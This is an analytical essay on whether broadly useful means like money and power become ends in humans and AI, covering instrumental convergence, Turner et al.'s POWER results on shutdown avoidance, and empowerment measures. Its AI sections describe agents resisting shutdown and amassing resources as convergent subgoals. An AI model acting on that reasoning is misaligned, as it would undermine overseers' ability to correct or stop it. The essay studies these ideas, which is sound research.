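# Does broad usefulness turn a means into an end? Money, knowledge and power in people and in trained AI

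## What does it mean for a means to become an end?

Most people want money for what it will buy, but some of them keep earning long after they can afford everything they want. In *The Functional Autonomy of Motives*, the psychologist Gordon Allport (1937) described a businessman, financially secure for years, who works himself into ill health and sometimes back into poverty to carry on his plans. He also described a miser who learned thrift when he was poor and hoards more fiercely now that he is no longer poor. On Allport's account, a means has become an end in both cases. John Stuart Mill had said much the same about money in the nineteenth century.

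Money, knowledge and power help with almost any aim, and people also seem to want them for their own sake. An obvious guess is that things turn into ends because they are useful for so much. The guess matters for artificial intelligence because developers now train single systems on many different tasks, and a few means (information, access, computing time) help with many of them.

The businessman's example does not settle whether a means can become an end, though. He may fear ruin, be trying to outdo a rival, or never have asked what the money is for. We need some definitions to tell these cases apart.

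### Ends, means and training

An intrinsic goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and would still pursue if it led to nothing further. An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues only because it leads to something else. Writers on AI often call intrinsic goals "terminal" or "final". An agent can want the same thing in both ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well partly for the child's sake and partly because he would otherwise lose sleep. So a means can become an end while remaining a means, as long as the agent comes to want it partly for its own sake.

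The same entry covers a case that fits neither definition. Holding your tongue when a drunk wakes you is an instance of being civil rather than a means to it. A person whose intrinsic goal is to be successful might likewise see a growing bank balance as part of being successful.

Rigoli (2025), in *On the origin of the reward function*, expresses the distinction between means and ends in numbers. A planning agent has a map of which actions lead to which outcomes, and it gives each outcome a number for how good it is in itself. Chocolate might get a ten and the fridge a zero. The agent still opens the fridge, because the map shows chocolate inside. The fridge would become an end only if its own number rose above zero.

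The terms for describing how learning might raise it come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. Reward is the signal that strengthens behaviour during training or experience, such as food for a hungry rat or a score for a program. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A value function is the agent's learned prediction of the reward that will follow from a situation. Credit assignment determines which earlier situations or actions a later reward strengthens.

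A language-model agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a command line, a browser or files. Suppose its task is to repair a program, and it first has to find a password. If the repair earns reward, credit assignment may also strengthen the search for the password, and the value function may come to assign a high value to having the password. Neither change makes the password an intrinsic goal. The high value may only be a correct prediction that reward is close.

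### What instrumental convergence claims

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have "drives" to improve themselves, protect themselves and their goals, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. The example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of Omohundro presenting the paper, is a chess robot. A robot that cares only about chess has reason to resist being switched off, because it could no longer play. It also has reason to gather space, time, matter and energy, because more of these would help with almost any goal, including chess.

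Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something counteracts it, and in *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) he called these tendencies instrumental subgoals. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, disliked the word because it suggests an urge, which is not what the argument claims. Nobody has a drive to file a tax return, though filing one averts trouble that would get in the way of most other things a person wants.

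Bostrom gave the idea its usual form and its name, instrumental convergence. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same few means, because those means raise the chance of success across a wide range of goals and situations. He lists five such means: survival, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology, and resources.

All of this concerns what agents have reason to pursue as means, and leaves open what they come to want for its own sake. Bostrom draws this distinction explicitly for survival. Humans seem to place some final value on staying alive, and an artificial agent need not, but it would often protect itself anyway. *Instrumental convergence*, an article on the reference site Arbital, illustrates the distinction with airline passengers. Everyone on an aeroplane has a ticket, which they bought because they wanted to go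 somewhere. It would be silly to conclude that passengers have an independent urge to buy tickets, and that any of them would buy another if you offered it.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, built a mathematical model in which resources are, by construction, only a means. They divide the universe into regions and let the agent's utility be a sum, U(s) = U₁(s₁) + … + Uₙ(sₙ), with one term for the final state of each region. If Uᵢ is constant, the agent is indifferent to what happens in region i. Resources do not appear in U and only determine which actions the agent can take. Extra resources can add to those options but never remove any, so the agent loses nothing by collecting resources wherever doing so yields at least as much as it uses up, and it gains whenever its best plan needs them. Such an agent therefore has reason to strip resources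 from regions it is indifferent to, even though it places no intrinsic value on the resources.

So a strong and general appetite for resources is not, by itself, evidence that an agent wants resources for their own sake. But the Arbital page describes an exception that raises the present question. Humans have an urge to find things out that is separate from any calculation of what the information is worth to them. The page traces this urge to ancestors that learned by reinforcement long before they could plan, and allows that some ways of developing AI might produce agents with a similar separate urge.

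### Three strengths of the breadth hypothesis

The breadth of a means, or its convergent usefulness, is the number or share of different ends it helps to reach. The breadth hypothesis is that the more broadly useful a means is, the more likely it is to become an intrinsic goal. This could mean any of three things.

1. Breadth is enough. If a means serves sufficiently many ends, an agent that learns to use it will come to want it for itself.
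2. Breadth raises the odds. Of two means alike in all other respects, the broader one is likelier to become an intrinsic goal.
3. Breadth only picks out candidates. The means that become ends come mostly from among the broad ones, and something else decides which.

Walking and speaking are an old counterexample to the claim that broad usefulness is enough to turn a means into an end. Few things serve more ends. Yet the psychologist William McDougall, objecting to the general idea that means turn into motives, argued that people practise walking, speaking and dressing to perfection and still do them for the sake of something else. Allport granted most of this, but replied that a skill is motivating in itself only while it is incomplete. People who are learning to drive are eager to drive, but once experienced they drive just to get to work. Learning and craftsmanship continue to motivate people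 because nobody finishes them. If Allport was right, people may keep wanting money because there is always more of it to get, and its broad usefulness may have little to do with it.

The interesting claim is that broad usefulness makes a means more likely to become an end. It is hard to test because means that differ in breadth usually differ in other ways too. At least six other properties might explain why a means becomes an end.

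One possible explanation is inborn drive. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* describes how survival, status and curiosity helped our ancestors to reproduce, and how people now value them as ends. In that account, a means became an end through evolution, and no individual had to learn it. Frequency of reward is harder to separate from breadth, since a thing with many uses also brings rewards more often. A thing with a single use might become an end just as readily if it brought rewards equally often. Rigoli notes that delay matters in standard models of conditioning, where a signal gains more value the sooner its reward follows. Scarcity may explain Allport's miser. Another possible factor is that money comes in units, so a person can always see whether they have more than last year. Social comparison is also a factor, and Bostrom attributes much of human accumulation to status,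 mates, friends and influence.

Money fits nearly all of these, except perhaps the inborn drive, so we can infer very little about why people love money from the fact that they do.

The claim about candidates is weak, but it would be false if narrow means became ends about as readily as broad ones. Allport has an awkward example here too, of an ex-sailor who is now a wealthy banker but still craves the sea. The sea had been useful to him only for earning a living.

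### The persistence test

Any version of the hypothesis requires a way to tell when a means has become an end. The natural test is the persistence test, in which we remove the payoff from the means, make sure the agent knows it is gone, and see whether the agent still pursues the means. The introductory site AISafety.info uses the same reasoning to explain instrumental goals. If you give to a charity to help the poor and learn that your money helps nobody, you stop giving.

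*The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) describes two standard laboratory tests that remove a payoff. An experimenter can spoil the end itself, for example by making the food unpleasant, or can change the setup so that the action no longer brings the reward and even prevents it.

An experiment on rats by Parkinson and colleagues, which Rigoli recounts, is a version of the first kind. The rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then made the sugar water undesirable by giving it with lithium chloride, which made the rats sick. Finally, the rats got a lever that produced only the cue, and they pressed it. Rigoli takes this as proof that the cue had become valuable in itself.

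It may be. But three other things can keep an agent going after the payoff has gone.

One is habit, a response that a familiar situation triggers regardless of what its outcome is now worth. An agent might keep collecting a means out of habit without wanting it. A test can rule this out by requiring an action the agent has never practised, as with Parkinson's lever. The glossary of *The amygdala*, a neuroscience paper, describes a stricter version with two levers, one that produces the cue and one that does nothing, so an agent that was merely restless would press both.

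People may also keep pursuing a means because they don't think about the end, which is closely related to habit. In *Overearning* (2013), Hsee, Zhang and colleagues played people pleasant piano music and let them interrupt it with an ugly sawing noise to earn chocolates. Chicago Booth Review's *Why You're Working Too Hard* (2013) gives the figures. People who needed only 20 presses per chocolate earned 10.7 on average and ate 4.3, though they knew beforehand that they could not take the rest away. This looks like wanting chocolates for the sake of having them, but a second experiment suggests another explanation. The prize was jokes, which participants had to get through in three minutes, and the best number to earn was about 6.6. People earned 11.3 without prompting, but only 6.9 if the experimenters first asked how many they wanted. A simple question should not remove an intrinsic goal,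 so the results better fit the researchers' view that people work until they are tired, not until they have enough. Allport's businessman could be doing the same.

Slow unlearning is a bigger problem. A value function learned over many rewarded trials does not drop to zero when the reward stops. In the most common model of conditioning, each trial moves the prediction a fixed fraction of the way towards the reward received. If the fraction is a tenth, about half of the old value remains after seven trials with no reward. In *Reward-Related Behavioral Paradigms for Addiction Research in the Mouse*, mice of a common laboratory strain took about 12 sessions to learn a response and about 8 to give it up once the reward had gone, so a test in the first of those 8 sessions would have found them still responding.

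This worry applies to Parkinson's rats. By Rigoli's description, they never saw the cue followed by spoiled sugar, so the value they had stored for the cue may just have been out of date. Rigoli considers the objection that such a stored prediction is not one of an agent's ends, and replies that anyone who thinks ends can be learned should be open to their arising this way. That seems fair as an account of how an end might begin, but a stored value that is gone a dozen trials later is not much of an end. Longer tests would help, but Rigoli also reports that learned values fade when the reward stays away, so a long enough test could weaken the value being tested. The most informative result would probably be how pursuit declines and whether it levels off above zero.

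The last confound is that the agent may be unsure whether the payoff is gone. Rigoli describes hungry rats that learned to press a lever for food, after which some of them ate until they were full. When the lever no longer delivered food, the full rats pressed it as often as the hungry ones, apparently because they had only eaten that food when hungry and had not learned that it was worth less to them when full. Once pressing brought food again, the full rats stopped within a few trials.

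People do something similar. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, trained students to press keys for two outcomes that were worth money, then announced that one of them would cost them money. Of 107 participants, 71 clearly changed their behaviour and 36 changed it much less. The 36 also rated the money-losing outcome higher than the others did, and persistence was more common among people who had misunderstood the announcement. How well the announcement had worked correlated only modestly (0.32) with how far people adjusted, so misunderstanding may not fully explain the persistence. Still, the researchers found the same relationship when they reanalysed two earlier experiments that had used food, where a participant who was full could reasonably keep earning snacks for later.

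A good planner can find even more reasons than a confused one to doubt that it has enough. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep gathering resources indefinitely to recount the paperclips, as long as it had nothing better to do and there was still a tiny chance of a mistake. The agent never wants resources for themselves. A rich man who keeps earning in case of a crash, an illness or a lawsuit is in much the same position, and no experimenter can assure him that his money will never be useful again. A language-model agent is easier to test, because its instructions can state that a resource will be of no use in the task. The experimenter then has to check that the agent understands this and acts as though it were true.

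## How did philosophers explain the love of money and power?

The idea that usefulness can turn a means into an end is older than psychology. John Gay, a country pastor who taught briefly at Cambridge (Schneewind, *John Gay*, 2012), gave an early version in 1731, in a dissertation on virtue published as the preface to a translation of King's *An Essay on the Origin of Evil*. One of his aims was to explain how people come to care about the happiness of others. According to Lustila's *John Gay and the Birth of Utilitarianism* (2018), he explained it by association. We connect the idea of our own happiness with the happiness of others, and the connection gives us a motive to help them. The same process could make any means pleasant in itself if it comes with pleasure often enough.

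### Learning to love money

The physician David Hartley heard of Gay's idea and built a theory of the whole mind on it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Hartley, he saw "association" as first a bodily process that produces ideas and then a mental one. In *Observations on Man* (1749), Hartley made money a leading example because nobody could suppose that a child is born loving it, so people must learn to. Anyone can watch the love of money grow from small beginnings in infancy until some old people care about little else.

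In Hartley's account, children notice that money buys things they enjoy, that other people prize it, and that those who have it get attention, titles, fine clothes and grand houses. Each of these experiences attaches another pleasant idea to money. Eventually the child wants a coin more than the weaker pleasures it could buy and, Hartley wrote, will prefer it to many pleasures available immediately.

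A child who gives up a sweet for a coin may expect to buy two sweets tomorrow, so that preference does not show that the coin has become an end. Hartley gives better evidence when he says that most people feel differently about the same sum in gold, silver or notes. All three buy the same things, so broad usefulness cannot explain the difference. A person who wanted money only for what it buys should hardly care which form it takes, unless they doubted that the notes were good. Association can explain the difference, because people have met some forms of money at pleasant moments more often than others.

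Hartley's theory also predicts too many misers, since nearly everyone spends a lifetime connecting money with pleasures. Hartley saw this problem. He thought the love of money would eventually destroy the desires it grew from if nothing checked it, and he named three checks. Young people want particular things badly enough to buy them, which weakens their reluctance to spend. Experience teaches people that riches cannot protect them from death, disease or, often, contempt. And eagerness for fame or learning leaves little room for avarice.

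Spending complicates the breadth hypothesis, because a means with many uses gives its owner many reasons to part with it. Each purchase associates money with another pleasure, but also gets the buyer used to letting it go. Hartley recognised both effects but gave no way to work out which is stronger.

### Where breadth comes in

In *Utilitarianism* (1863), Mill discussed the love of money as part of his argument that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He held that the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it, so he had to show that people desire nothing except happiness as an end. Money and virtue look like exceptions, since some people want them for their own sake.

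Mill argued that virtue, though originally only a means to happiness, can become part of a person's happiness, and he used money to illustrate how. In itself, money is no more attractive than a heap of shiny pebbles, and it is worth only what it will buy. Yet many people want to have money more than they want to use it, and this desire keeps growing while their desires for the things it could buy fade. Mill concluded that these people had come to count money as part of their happiness because they associated it with the pleasures it buys.

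Mill thought power and fame differ from money because they bring some immediate pleasure, which at least seems natural. But he thought their strongest attraction is how much they help us get everything else we wish for. This creates a strong association between them and "all our objects of desire", which makes the direct desire for power or fame intense. In some people, that desire becomes stronger than every other.

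This is the breadth hypothesis, or close to it. The psychologist B. F. Skinner later made a similar claim about generalized reinforcers, learned rewards such as money that people can exchange for many basic ones. But Mill uses breadth only to explain why the desire for power is so strong. On his theory, an association with one great pleasure could be enough to make power an end. His general principle also covers things that are "otherwise associated with" the satisfaction of our basic desires, so a thing need not be useful at all to become an end.

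Using something often is also different from using it for many purposes. A man who uses his power every day to get one thing he loves might form as strong an association as a man who uses it for thirty different things. Neither Mill nor Hartley gave a reason to think that variety strengthens the association more than frequency alone.

Mill explained the love of virtue in the same way as the love of money, but it is doubtful that broad usefulness matters to his explanation of virtue. He said that people originally have no motive to be virtuous except that it leads to pleasure and, above all, protects them from pain. To strengthen a weak will to do right, he proposed making the person associate doing right with pleasure and doing wrong with pain, which a parent could do with one kind of reward and one kind of punishment. One could argue that virtue is broadly useful, since an honest person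 gets other people's help with all sorts of projects, but Mill doesn't make that argument.

Hartley's explanation of the love of praise is similar. Parents praise a child for responding to praise and reproach a child who is indifferent to it, so praise produces a love of praise. The child does not need to discover first that a good reputation is useful for many things. Both examples support association as an explanation, but neither is evidence that broad usefulness matters.

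Hartley did give one reason for broad means to gain more value. He said that riches, honours, power and learning are all means to one another, and that the pleasures associated with each transfer to the others. Money can pay for an education, which can lead to honours, which can lead to power. A broad means would therefore gain value even from ends that it serves only indirectly. Hartley expected the pleasures of having these things to become more and more alike. But he also thought that the desires for them restrain one another, so we cannot tell from his theory whether a person who comes to love money would be more or less likely to love learning.

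### The value of keeping options open

The German sociologist and philosopher Georg Simmel gave a reason why variety should matter in its own right. In *The Philosophy of Money* (1900), he argued that most means are gone once they have been used, but a tool survives and can serve purposes that nobody foresaw. He called money the purest tool, because it has no purpose of its own and can serve almost any. A sum of money is therefore worth more than any single thing it could buy, because it also gives its owner the freedom to choose something else, or to choose later.

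Suppose that tomorrow you will need either a coat or a train ticket, with equal chances. Whichever you need will be worth 10 to you, and the other will be worth nothing. A voucher for the coat is worth 10 half the time, or 5 on average. Enough cash to buy either one is worth 10. The difference of 5 is Simmel's bonus, and it comes only from the variety of things the cash can buy, because you will make only one purchase in any case.

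But the bonus is purely instrumental. If you learn today that you will need the coat, the voucher is also worth 10 and the bonus disappears. So Simmel's point explains why it is sensible to prefer money to most other possessions, much as Bostrom's thesis explains why almost any agent has reason to gather resources. Simmel's point does not explain why anyone would want money for its own sake.

For that step Simmel relied on two other mechanisms. One is that value spreads along connections of every kind, so a whole family shares in the honour of one member, and readers overrate the minor works of a great poet. The other is that people have limited attention, so the best way to reach a distant goal is often to concentrate entirely on the next step, as if it were the goal. As technology and the division of labour make the chains of steps longer, people can lose sight of the goals altogether.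 Both mechanisms would work just as well on a narrow means, such as a single bolt that an engineer perfects while forgetting the bridge.

Simmel thought money was the most extreme case of a means becoming an end, partly because of its breadth. He argued that the craving for money must grow as money becomes a purer means, by which he meant partly that it buys more kinds of things and partly that it has fewer qualities of its own. This lack of qualities protects a miser from disappointment. Someone who longs for a house may buy it and find that the roof leaks, but someone who only wants to have money gets exactly what he wanted. So if Simmel was right, money's lack of qualities may explain the craving for it as much as its breadth does.

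### Money, land and cocoa

If the craving for money grows with what money can buy, people should love it more in societies where it buys more. Simmel thought ancient Greece and modern Europe fitted this pattern. The Greek economy was based on farming, people used money mainly for consumption, and Plato and Aristotle considered it a necessary evil. Modern economies use money mainly for production, and Simmel thought most people in them treat it as an ultimate purpose.

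Simmel also gave a second explanation for the same history. He wrote that greed is at its worst when religion and modest everyday satisfactions have lost their hold on people, as in the decline of Greece and Rome. On this explanation, people turn to money because they have no other ends left. We cannot tell which explanation is right by comparing two periods that differ in so many ways.

Simmel's discussion of land is more of a problem for the breadth hypothesis. Land brought its owners income, security and social power, but they also valued it for itself and made sacrifices to keep it. At the height of Greek civilisation, selling family land was an offence against one's ancestors and children. In the Middle Ages, Simmel said, land stood outside ordinary exchange altogether. He reported that the clergy supposedly owned almost half of England's land at the start of the fourteenth century,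 and Church land could not be sold or given away.

Among the Greeks, land had far fewer uses than money, and part of its special value came from people not treating it as something to exchange. Simmel adds that its supply was hard to increase, which made it a good symbol of a family's permanence. So the Greeks came to value land as an end more readily than money. Broad usefulness can still be one influence among several, but on this evidence scarcity and family feeling can outweigh it.

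Simmel also mentions that the chronicler Peter Martyr praised the cocoa the ancient Mexicans used as money, because nobody could hoard it secretly for long and this prevented avarice. If Martyr was right, a general means of exchange did not become an end when it was perishable. This is close to the comparison we need, between kinds of money that have roughly the same breadth of use but differ in durability. But it is a single second-hand remark, and people who could not hoard cocoa may still have wanted to.

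Even within one economy, people get attached to different things. Simmel described collectors who lock up precious objects and never enjoy them. He also compared the miser, who enjoys having money, with the spendthrift, who enjoys the moment of spending it and cares little for what he buys. Money is equally useful to both men, so its broad usefulness cannot explain why one comes to value having it and the other spending it.

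### What does a miser want?

Mill's claim that money becomes "part of" happiness drew criticism because he had defined happiness as pleasure and the absence of pain, and a coin is neither. Moore (1903), in the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica*, asked whether the coins themselves were supposed to be in the owner's mind, among his pleasant feelings. If so, Moore wrote, we might as well say that a table is the same thing as the room it stands in. He accused Mill of erasing the distinction between means and ends, on which Mill's own theory depended, and traced the mistake to confusing what people desire with what is desirable. A miser's love of money, for example, does not show that money is worth loving.

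Henry Sidgwick, writing before Moore, read Mill more charitably. He took "part of happiness" to be loose wording in a book for the general public, since Mill also called things like money "sources" of happiness. He thought Mill was contrasting the state of mind of someone who values money only for buying things with that of someone, such as a miser, who gets pleasure just from knowing he has it, with no thought of spending it.

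In that form, the psychological claim survives both objections. Experience may well make owning money pleasant, whatever that implies about happiness or morality. But Sidgwick's wording raises a further doubt, because the miser may want money only for the pleasure of having it. Money would then still be a means, though to a different end.

Suppose a miser is offered a trade in which he gives up his money, forgets that he did so, and believes for the rest of his life that he still has it. He should accept if he wants only the feeling of having money, but refuse if he wants the money itself. Mill would probably have objected to this distinction, because he held that desiring a thing and finding the idea of it pleasant are the same psychological fact under two names. On his view, the pleasure a miser takes in the thought of his money is his desire for it, not something further that he uses the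 money to get.

Simmel suggested that the miser wants power, and thought that not every miser dreams of the things he could buy. He saw money, like power, as stored possibility. A rich man who is not spending can still do things that a poor man cannot, just as a pianist who is not playing still has an ability that others lack. The miser enjoys this ability, and he would lose it by spending. Simmel used the idea to explain why avarice is common in old age, when pleasures and ideals lose their appeal. Some old people become tyrannical or cling to influence, and others hoard. Hartley had also thought that the love of money grows with age, especially when a person's favourite pleasures have gone stale or are out of reach.

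If Simmel was right, breadth matters because it gives money's owner power, which has little to do with association. A voucher that could buy only coats would give its owner hardly any power, so only a broad means could satisfy this kind of miser. But his intrinsic goal would then be power, and having money would be part of being powerful, just as a growing bank balance can be part of being successful. Breadth would explain why his desire for power leads him to want money, but not why he wants power in the first place.

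### Motives that outlive their origin

Mill recognized that people can also keep pursuing something they have stopped wanting. He wrote that the will arises from desire but can come under the control of habit, and that a habit is no sign that its object is good in itself. He was discussing people of settled virtue, but the point could also apply to a miser, and it causes difficulties for the theory that Allport proposed in 1937.

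Allport argued against McDougall and Freud, who traced all adult motives back to a few instincts. He held that adult motives grow out of earlier ones and then become independent of them, as a grown tree no longer lives off its seed, and he called this functional autonomy. His theory goes further than Hartley's, in which money keeps its appeal through associations that daily life renews. Allport thought the connection with the original motive was only historical.

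Most of Allport's examples do not depend on broad usefulness. A musician first practises because a rebuke stung him, and comes to love his instrument more than anything else. A student takes a course because it meets at a convenient hour and becomes absorbed in the subject for life. A woman looks after a child she did not want, partly because she fears what the neighbours will say, and comes to love him so much that she stands by him when he turns out to be a criminal. A good workman cannot bring himself to do a sloppy job, even when his high standards cost him money. Simmel had contrasted skill with money because a worker can rarely take a skill from one trade to another. If Allport described these people correctly, means with very few uses can become ends.

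Allport's experimental evidence is weaker. Rats that had learned a long route to a goal kept taking it for a time after they had learned a shorter one. When an experimenter irritated rats' ears with collodion, the rats tried to clean it off. A month after the experiment began, they were still cleaning their ears far more than usual, although a microscope showed no irritation. Industrial workers who had sped up for special incentives kept up the pace when the incentives stopped. Any of these could be habit, and Allport himself took the rats on the long route as evidence of how strong "old and useless habits" can be. Nobody checked whether the rats or the workers would learn something new to get what they supposedly wanted, as Parkinson's rats did when they pressed an unfamiliar lever for their cue.

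The stories about people are harder to explain as habit, because the ex-sailor who longs for the sea is no longer at sea. But Allport chose them to show that motives can become independent, and he did not count how often this happens. For every musician who came to love the instrument, there may be many children who practised to please their parents and quit as soon as they could. His examples therefore show at most that a means can become an end without being broadly useful. They don't show whether broad usefulness makes this more likely.

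## How can the breadth of a means be measured?

To find out whether broad usefulness makes a means more likely to become an end, we need to be able to say which of two means is broader. Counting uses is a poor measure, because the count depends on how finely we divide them. Cash has thousands of uses if we count each kind of thing it buys, but only one if we count buying as a single use. Counting also gives a use the same weight whether the means guarantees success or barely helps.

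AI researchers have proposed two better measures. One is the value of the best result an agent could get, averaged over many possible goals. The other leaves goals out and measures how much an agent's actions influence its future.

### The best an agent could do

Suppose an agent must choose between a narrow door that leads to one outcome and a wide door that leads to three others. We don't know what the agent wants, so we give each outcome an independent random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The agent knows the values and will take the best outcome it can reach.

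The narrow door is worth 1/2 on average and the wide door is worth 3/4, because the best of n such draws averages n/(n + 1). The agent also prefers the wide door in 3/4 of cases, since each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the best and three of them are behind that door.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of average into a general measure, which they call POWER. They wanted to capture power in the sense of being able to achieve a wide range of goals. Their setting is a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and gets a reward that depends on the state it is in. The formula is

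POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state whose POWER we want, such as standing behind the wide door. R is a reward function, which gives every state a number and so represents one possible goal. D is the probability distribution we draw R from, and E means the average over those draws. The discount rate γ (gamma), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step it is delayed. V*_R(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward that an agent with goal R can get from s by acting perfectly. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent cannot change it. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step, which stops it from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

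If each outcome behind the doors is a state where the agent can stay forever, the formula gives 1/2 for standing behind the narrow door and 3/4 for the wide one, as before. We could define the breadth of a means as the difference between an agent's POWER with it and without it.

On this measure, extra uses add less and less. A fourth outcome behind the wide door would raise the average from 0.75 to 0.80, but a hundredth would add only about 0.0001. So one means could have many times as many uses as another and hardly any more POWER. (This is partly because the values have a ceiling of 1. If a few outcomes could be vastly better than the rest, extra outcomes would go on adding a lot.)

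Agents don't always choose the option with more POWER. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that can either go straight to a state with two possible outcomes or make a detour to a state from which it can reach those two and a third. The detour has more POWER, 3/4 against 2/3, but it is better only if the third outcome is the best one, so the direct route is optimal for 2/3 of goals. Agents can therefore use a broader means less often than a narrower one. If learning turns means into ends by strengthening whatever an agent does most, POWER might be the wrong thing to measure.

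The formula also assumes that the agent acts perfectly. Turner and colleagues point out that some choice of lottery numbers would win you the jackpot, but it would be odd to say that you have the power to win. They therefore define a second version of POWER that replaces perfect action with the best plan the agent knows of. In their example, one state leads to two outcomes that are both easy to reach. Another leads to three, but two of these each require a single correct action out of an astronomical number. A perfect agent has more POWER in the state with three outcomes, but an agent that is still exploring is better off in the state with two. The breadth of a means for a learner therefore depends on which uses the learner has discovered.

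### Influence without goals

The older measure is empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in *Empowerment* (2005). They started from the observation that more sugar gives a bacterium more options, as more social status does for a chimpanzee and more money does for a person. They also mention the board game Othello, where players made a breakthrough in strategy by paying attention to how many moves they had available.

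Counting actions isn't enough, because different actions can have the same result and one action can have different results on different occasions. The researchers dealt with this by treating the world as a communication channel. The agent sends a message by acting and receives it later through its senses. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel:

empowerment = max I(A; S)

A is a sequence of n actions, and S is what the agent senses at the end of it. I(A; S) is their mutual information, the average number of bits of information S provides about A. The maximum is over all the ways the agent could choose its actions.

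When each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable end states the agent can bring about. The agent behind the wide door can bring about three, so its empowerment is about 1.6 bits. Behind the narrow door, where it can bring about only one, its empowerment is zero. Empowerment is also zero for an agent that faces a thousand possible futures but can't influence which of them happens.

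This formula has the apparent advantage of not including a distribution of goals, but we still have to decide which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with your left hand is different from turning it with your right. It isn't if you look only at the page, but it is if you also feel your hands move. They therefore count only differences that the agent can perceive. They acknowledge the odd consequence that an animal that lives in total darkness and can produce a flash of light has more empowerment if it can see the flash, whether or not the flash is useful to it.

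The difference between empowerment and POWER is easiest to see when the choices don't matter to anyone. Suppose one control panel lets you choose among 1,024 shades of grey for its casing, and another has four buttons that each do something you might want done. The grey panel gives you 10 bits of empowerment and the useful one gives you 2. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that the gap can be arbitrarily large. An assistant that maximised a person's empowerment could choose an interface with huge influence over irrelevant details instead of one that let the person achieve every goal they might have.

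They also compared the measures in simulated random environments designed to exclude this problem. Empowerment and a measure of goal attainment still agreed on the best state only about as often as a coin flip would.

Their measure of attainment differs from POWER. For each goal on a list, they take the probability that a person who tried would achieve it and raise it to an exponent ζ (zeta), which can be set to 1 or more. They then add up the results and take the logarithm. Suppose one means gives you a 50% chance at each of five goals, and another makes two goals certain. With ζ = 1 the sums are 2.5 and 2, so the means with five uses scores higher. With ζ = 2 they are 1.25 and 2, so the means with two uses scores higher. Even with an agreed list of goals, we still have to decide how much weight to give reliability relative to variety.

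The breadth hypothesis is about how many ends a means serves, so a measure that includes ends suits it better than empowerment does. Empowerment is more useful for stating a rival idea, that some agents have a drive for control regardless of what they can do with it.

### Whose goals count?

Changing the distribution of goals can completely change POWER. If the outcome behind the narrow door is always worth 0.9, the narrow door beats the wide one on average, 0.9 to 0.75, and an agent would choose the wide door in only about 27% of draws. If instead the three outcomes behind the wide door are three brands of the same coat, so that anyone who values one values the others equally, the wide door is worth 1/2, the same as the narrow one. In the extreme case, as Turner and colleagues note, a goal of being shut down gives the most POWER to the state of being shut down.

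They get round this by asking what holds for most goals, in a particular sense of "most". They start with any reward function, consider every way of rearranging its values among the states, and count how many rearrangements make each of two options the better one. One option counts as larger if, after we relabel the states, the possibilities it leaves open include a copy of those the other leaves open. Under some conditions on how the options connect, at least as many rearrangements favour the larger option as favour the smaller one, whatever the starting reward function.

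Turner and colleagues mainly apply their result to shutdown. An agent that is switched off stays in one state forever, while a running agent can usually settle in any of several. For an agent that cares about its average reward over the long run, avoiding shutdown is best under most rearrangements. The vote gives every rearrangement equal weight, but they say some are more likely in practice because designers try to specify good goals.

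### When can we rank means at all?

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, asked what we can conclude if we know almost nothing about an agent's goals. He assumed only that the agent maximises expected utility, that it prefers some outcomes to others, that any set of preferences is possible, and that every outcome is equally likely to be a favourite. He then compared positions by the set of lotteries they make available, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

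If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, such an agent is more likely than not to choose the first. If the first also extends the possibilities in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. Tarsney thinks all-purpose resources such as money, energy and computing power come close to meeting this stronger condition, with some idealisation. Free information meets the weaker one, because an agent can always ignore what it has learned and act as it would have anyway.

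He also considered positions that lead to different outcomes, where one position's set of lotteries contains a relabelled copy of the other's. An agent with unknown goals is then at least as likely to choose the larger set as the smaller one, and strictly more likely if the copy lies entirely inside the larger set without touching its boundary.

But many pairs fit none of these conditions, and Tarsney proved that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions so as to predict the choices of agents with unknown goals. His proof uses two options, which we can illustrate with four outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

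An agent that would be happy with anything except one disaster should rule out the disaster, which makes a good outcome certain. The other option would give it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that wants one outcome and nothing else should raise that outcome's probability, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success instead of 1/3. Which option is more powerful therefore depends on what the agent wants.

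This is awkward for the breadth hypothesis. Tarsney's positive results apply most clearly to different amounts of the same thing, such as money. Testing the hypothesis requires comparing different things, such as money and knowledge, and these will often resemble the pair in his proof. For instance, savings mostly protect people from disasters, while a rare skill may help them get one thing they badly want.

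The problem is less serious for an agent that could get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome it chooses, because that position is at least as good as any other for every goal. Tarsney expects his results to predict less in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from absolute power and seeking it has serious drawbacks.

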